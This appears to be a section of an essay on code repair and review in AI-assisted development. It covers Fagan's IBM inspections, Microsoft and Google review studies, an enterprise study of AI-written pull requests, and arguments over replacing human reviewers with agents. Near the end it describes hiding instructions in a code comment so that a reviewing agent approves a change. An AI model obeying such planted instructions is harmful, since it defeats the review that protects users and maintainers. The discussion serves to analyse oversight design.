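A repairer that didn't write the draft may replace it instead of fixing it. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) gave three GPT-5 models failed programs written by human contestants on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and compared the models' repairs with the contestants' own. The models changed more lines than necessary and sometimes wrote a new solution. They also solved more problems from scratch than when they had to patch a failed program, even if that program was close to a correct one.

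In such cases the repairer is really a second generator, and the draft gets in its way.

*A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) found that writing a new answer had a similar advantage on hard arithmetic problems. When the system was told correctly which answers were wrong, new answers guided by stored lessons from past mistakes corrected 46.6% of the errors. Reflexion, a method in which a model reflects on its failure and tries again, corrected 10.5% over five rounds. The stored lessons may account for much of this difference.

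Repair rates also vary with the source of the errors. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model on programs they had not written. They fixed 66% to 76% of the bugs written by people, but only 13% to 17% of those in failed programs by gpt-oss-20b. The tasks that gpt-oss-20b failed may simply have been harder. When the models also saw how the programs behaved on tests, they fixed 45% to 50% of gpt-oss-20b's bugs. Without that evidence, they left most of these bugs unfixed, even though they were not repairing their own work.

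#### The comparison that is missing

Some experiments use a separate repairer. In Wynter's study of planted defects, the author, critic and repairer were all different. But the study had no condition in which an author repaired its own pull request, so it can't show whether a separate repairer does better than the author.

In other systems, the agent called the repairer is also the generator. ExecCritic's repair agent, for example, writes the first patch and then revises it in response to another agent's test. Tao, Peng and colleagues add that the two agents can still misread the problem report in the same way.

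*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) comes closer by varying the sizes of the generator, the critic and the refiner separately, and by including pipelines in which the refiner revises the draft without a critique. Comparing pipelines with and without a critique can separate the value of the critique from that of another pass. But a refiner of a different size also differs in ability, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of having a model that didn't write the draft repair it.

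Apparently no one has yet compared how the author, the critic and a third party of equal ability revise the same drafts in response to the same critiques. The third party could be the author's own model in a new session, tested with and without a record of how the draft was written, to separate the effect of knowing the work from that of bias toward one's own draft. Some of the critiques should be deliberately wrong. If the author's knowledge matters most, the author should reject more of the false critiques than the others do. If its bias matters more, the third party should act on more of the justified critiques without also accepting more of the false ones.

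## What human reviewers add

Software companies had to decide who should check a repair long before language models existed. In the 1970s, Fagan created a formal review at IBM called the *inspection*, in which the author repairs the work and someone else has to verify the repairs. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the method and gives IBM's early results.

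### Fagan's inspections

An inspection team usually has four members: the designer who planned the program, the coder who wrote it, a tester, and a moderator, who runs the process and preferably comes from an unrelated project. If the same person designed and coded the program, a programmer from a similar project takes the coder's place. The work goes through five steps:

1. The designer explains the design to the team.
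2. Each member studies the material alone, with a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
3. The team meets. One member, the *reader*, paraphrases the work piece by piece while the others look for errors. The moderator records the errors, and the team doesn't stop to search for solutions.
4. The author makes the repairs.
5. The moderator checks that the author has resolved every problem.

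The reader normally comes from a neighboring stage. The coder explains the designer's plan, and the designer often explains the code. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a manual for other companies, warns that developers who read out their own work may unintentionally cover up an error, because they explain what they intended. A reader from a neighboring stage also knows what the program is for, whereas a fresh language model session has only the context the builder gives it.

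During a software inspection meeting, the team's only aim is to find errors. Fagan (2002), in *A History of Software Inspections*, writes that adding even one other aim made inspections significantly worse at finding defects. He gives no figures, but if he is right, builders should be wary of asking a critic to write the repair in the same step.

### Checking the repairs

The last step, the follow-up, is meant to catch bad fixes. Less formal reviews of the time, called walk-throughs, had no such step. If the author has reworked more than 5% of the material, the whole team inspects all of it again. Otherwise, the moderator may check the repairs without the team or call the team back. IBM also lets the moderator order a second inspection as soon as the first meeting ends, for example if the team found more than one major problem per 25 lines of code. Work can't move to the next phase without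 the moderator's formal approval.

In the weather-station example, the repair added two lines to a three-line function, so the team would inspect the whole function again. The reader would have to put `if not total` into words, perhaps as "if the readings add up to zero". Someone on the team might then think of a day with readings of −5 and 5.

Fagan also recommends a simple inspection of each fix made during testing, as soon as it compiles, because a bad fix at that stage means repeating the tests.

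In IBM's main trial, three designers and 13 programmers built part of an operating system. After subtracting the time for the inspections and repairs, inspecting the design saved 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines, and inspecting the code saved another 51. A third inspection, after the programmers had tested their own parts, took 20 hours more than it saved, and IBM dropped it. In later testing, the inspected code had 38% fewer errors than similar code that had gone through walk-throughs.

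Fagan also reports on a business program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and the programmers' tests found another eight per thousand. Acceptance testing and six months of use found no more, so the inspections caught 82% of the known errors.

These results come from the method's creator and his employer, and they cover the process as a whole, so they don't show how many bad fixes the follow-up caught. Later research also cast doubt on the value of the meeting, which Fagan had said finds far more errors than preparation does. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which reviewers found most defects while preparing alone, and another in which teams that met found about as many defects as teams that didn't.

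IBM also noticed a problem with incentives. Inspectors know they will soon have their own work inspected by colleagues, so if managers use the error counts to judge programmers, inspectors may report fewer errors and call them less severe. The second person in the bribery experiments also had something to gain from a bad decision.

### What modern code review finds

Most companies have replaced inspections with a lighter process in which reviewers comment on a change through a software tool, each in their own time. A 2018 study by Sadowski and others found that most changes at Google had a single reviewer. The lighter process has no moderator, so the reviewer who asked for a repair usually decides whether it is good enough.

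Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. In both surveyed groups, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for review. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those pointed out simple logical errors, such as an overlooked case. Another 29% concerned readability, coding practices and unnecessary code.

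The 14% doesn't directly measure recall. A reviewer who reads a correct change has no defect to report, and Bacchelli and Bird didn't count the defects that reviewers missed. But the interviews suggest that reviewers missed some important ones. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while overlooking security problems.

The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change and the reason for it. Programmers said finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review. In the survey, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed. A human review is therefore much more useful when the reviewer already knows the code.

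McIntosh's *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices* examined three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Defects found after release were linked to review coverage (the share of changes reviewed), reviewer participation and reviewer expertise. Low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component, and low participation with up to five. Poor review may not have caused all of these defects, because the components that few people review may also be ones that few people understand.

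Apparently no one has measured how carefully reviewers read the revised version of a change after asking for a repair. By then they understand the change better, which should help. But they may read only the lines they commented on, and the review tool may encourage this by showing only what has changed since their last review.

### Twice the output and the same attention

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests.

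| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. If reviewers had examined the additional changes as closely as before, we would expect the number of reviews with comments to have grown too, although a reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read the change carefully.

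Fagan's method would need far more time than such a company has. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44 pull requests, and the median pull request changed 61 lines. Fagan's rates for operating-system code are 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. At those rates, a team of four would need about 160 person-hours to inspect 44 changes of that size, or roughly one full-time inspector for every developer. At Aetna's faster rates, the team would need about 35 person-hours.

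#### No visible loss of quality

He et al. found no sign that quality had suffered. The share of pull requests that undo earlier work fell slightly. Within one or two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

If review by people had been catching many serious errors, one might expect more of them to show up once people reviewed less. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught those errors, or perhaps human reviewers had never caught many. A third explanation is that the measures are too weak to detect the damage, and there are several reasons to take it seriously:

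- The company decides which pull requests to label as AI-written, and the label may favor safer changes.
- The researchers couldn't see which files a later fix touched, so they couldn't link it to a particular earlier change.
- They looked for follow-up fixes by the same author, so this test misses errors that a colleague repaired.
- Neither measure covers service failures, code that becomes harder to maintain, or defects that nobody has noticed.

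He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The larger increase in bug fixes could point to a problem, but the researchers had no access to the company's list of reported problems, so they can't tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

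AI-written changes also weren't easier to review. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, they drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus thinks the company is right to move away from human review and that most teams should go further. He argues that human reviewers rarely find deep errors, and that agents can check style, explain a change and look for defects at lower cost. People tend to approve agent-written code because it looks right and passes its tests, so requiring their approval creates a queue without making the software much safer. As agents catch more errors, human reviewers have fewer left to find, but their time costs as much as before. Monperrus would therefore have independent agents approve routine changes and keep human review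 for high-risk changes, new architecture and code that legally requires a responsible person.

The enterprise study supports the point about queues and hasty approvals. The claim that agents can replace people as critics has weaker support. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies heavily on how well agents solve programming tasks, which is a different skill from judging a finished solution. On BOBA-Bench, strong models that reviewed plausible but often faulty code did little better than guessing, though people didn't review the same code and might have done no better. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, but in Song's experiment one model's results varied widely between runs on the same items.

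The argument also assumes that each improvement in agents leaves less for a person to do, but that depends on which errors remain. A person who catches fewer errors than the model can still be worth adding if they catch some that it misses. In the earlier example of shared blind spots, the critic missed 60 of the author's 100 errors, including 50 that it could never catch. A person who catches only 30% of errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the models', would find 18 of those 60.

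For security review, Monperrus suggests using specialized models, though these may share some of the author's blind spots too.

### People and models reviewing together

A human critic and an AI critic can work together. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than the programmers OpenAI paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false alarms. Both models are now old, so the exact results matter less than the division of labor, in which the model found possible bugs and people discarded the false ones. This filtering is useful in a loop because a false alarm can lead the repairer to break correct code.

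Kamalı and colleagues cite a later, less encouraging finding that reviewers with AI help reported more minor issues but no more serious defects. The AI's suggestions may have drawn their attention to easier problems, which some of Microsoft's reviewers were already choosing over harder ones without AI.

The best evidence on teams of humans and AI comes from medicine. In January 2026, *The Lancet* published the full results of a Swedish randomized trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, AI software estimated the risk of cancer, marked suspicious areas, and sent most of the images to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not cause more false alarms. In the interim results, AI support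 had also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial is much stronger evidence than most studies of code review, because women were randomly assigned to groups and later diagnoses showed which cancers the readers had missed. But it can't show whether a mixed team would catch errors introduced by a repair, because nobody revises a mammogram in response to a critique and sends it back to the same reader.

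The trial also measured what software adds to radiologists. Measuring what radiologists add to software would have required a third group in which the software decided alone. The result does show that a second human reader isn't always the best addition to the first. The software may have detected different things, or it may have helped by directing the radiologists' time to the riskiest images.

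### Where a person's attention is worth spending

#### Knowing what the work is for

Tests and models usually work from the written request, so they can miss a mistake in the request itself, such as asking for a mean of 0 on days without readings. Someone who uses the weather station's data would know that a false zero spoils the monthly average. Microsoft's reviewers often looked for this kind of knowledge outside the code, and in 20% to 40% of reviews they went to talk to the author in person.

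An agent can also ask questions, and a builder can write down more of the background, so a human reviewer's remaining advantage is knowing things that nobody thought to write down. The person who requested the work is more likely to have this knowledge than a programmer who happens to be free, even if the programmer is better at reading code.

#### Answering for the decision

A company can ask a person to explain an approval and hold that person responsible for it. Kamalı and colleagues want people at the main decision points partly for this reason. Monperrus accepts that the law often assumes a named human decision-maker, but argues that reviewing every change is the wrong way to provide one.

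Responsibility gives a person a reason to look for errors and the standing to refuse, but it doesn't by itself make them better at finding errors. Fagan recalls that, before inspections, people often signed specifications when the deadline arrived, rarely with a clear understanding of what was in them. The startup that Manji studied also can't be sure what some of its approvals mean. In either case, the company can't rely on a signature as evidence that someone checked the work.

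#### Making different mistakes

Some evidence suggests that people and models fail in different ways. GPT-4's repairs succeeded more often when people explained the faults than when GPT-4 did, though those people may just have been better at diagnosis than a 2023 model. Some attacks also work on only one kind of reviewer. An attacker can hide instructions in a code comment to make a reviewing agent approve the change, whereas a human reviewer might overlook the comment but wouldn't obey it. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defense against this attack.

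People lose this advantage if they only check an agent's findings, as the engineer at Manji's startup did. To find what the agent missed, a person has to read at least part of the work before seeing the agent's review.

#### Choosing what to read

Fagan found that most teams became less effective after two hours of inspection and recovered after doing something else, so he limited them to two sessions a day, each no longer than two hours. He also came to think that people should leave mechanical faults to tools and concentrate on errors that would otherwise surface in testing or use. Developers who now merge twice as many changes have even more reason to ration their attention, as the Claude Code team does with its risk classifier.

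Fagan's records suggest that the number of errors already found is another signal. If inspections usually catch half of all errors and one finds ten in a module, about ten probably remain. IBM's managers could respond by inspecting the module again, testing it harder or having someone rewrite it. Someone building an agent loop could similarly send a human reviewer any change in which the critic found many faults or the repairer rewrote more than 5% of the code.

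This works only if the critic catches a fairly constant share of errors. A critic that can't detect a certain kind of error will report few faults in a program full of such errors, and the program will look safe. So a builder also needs people to read a random sample of the changes the critic passed without comment.
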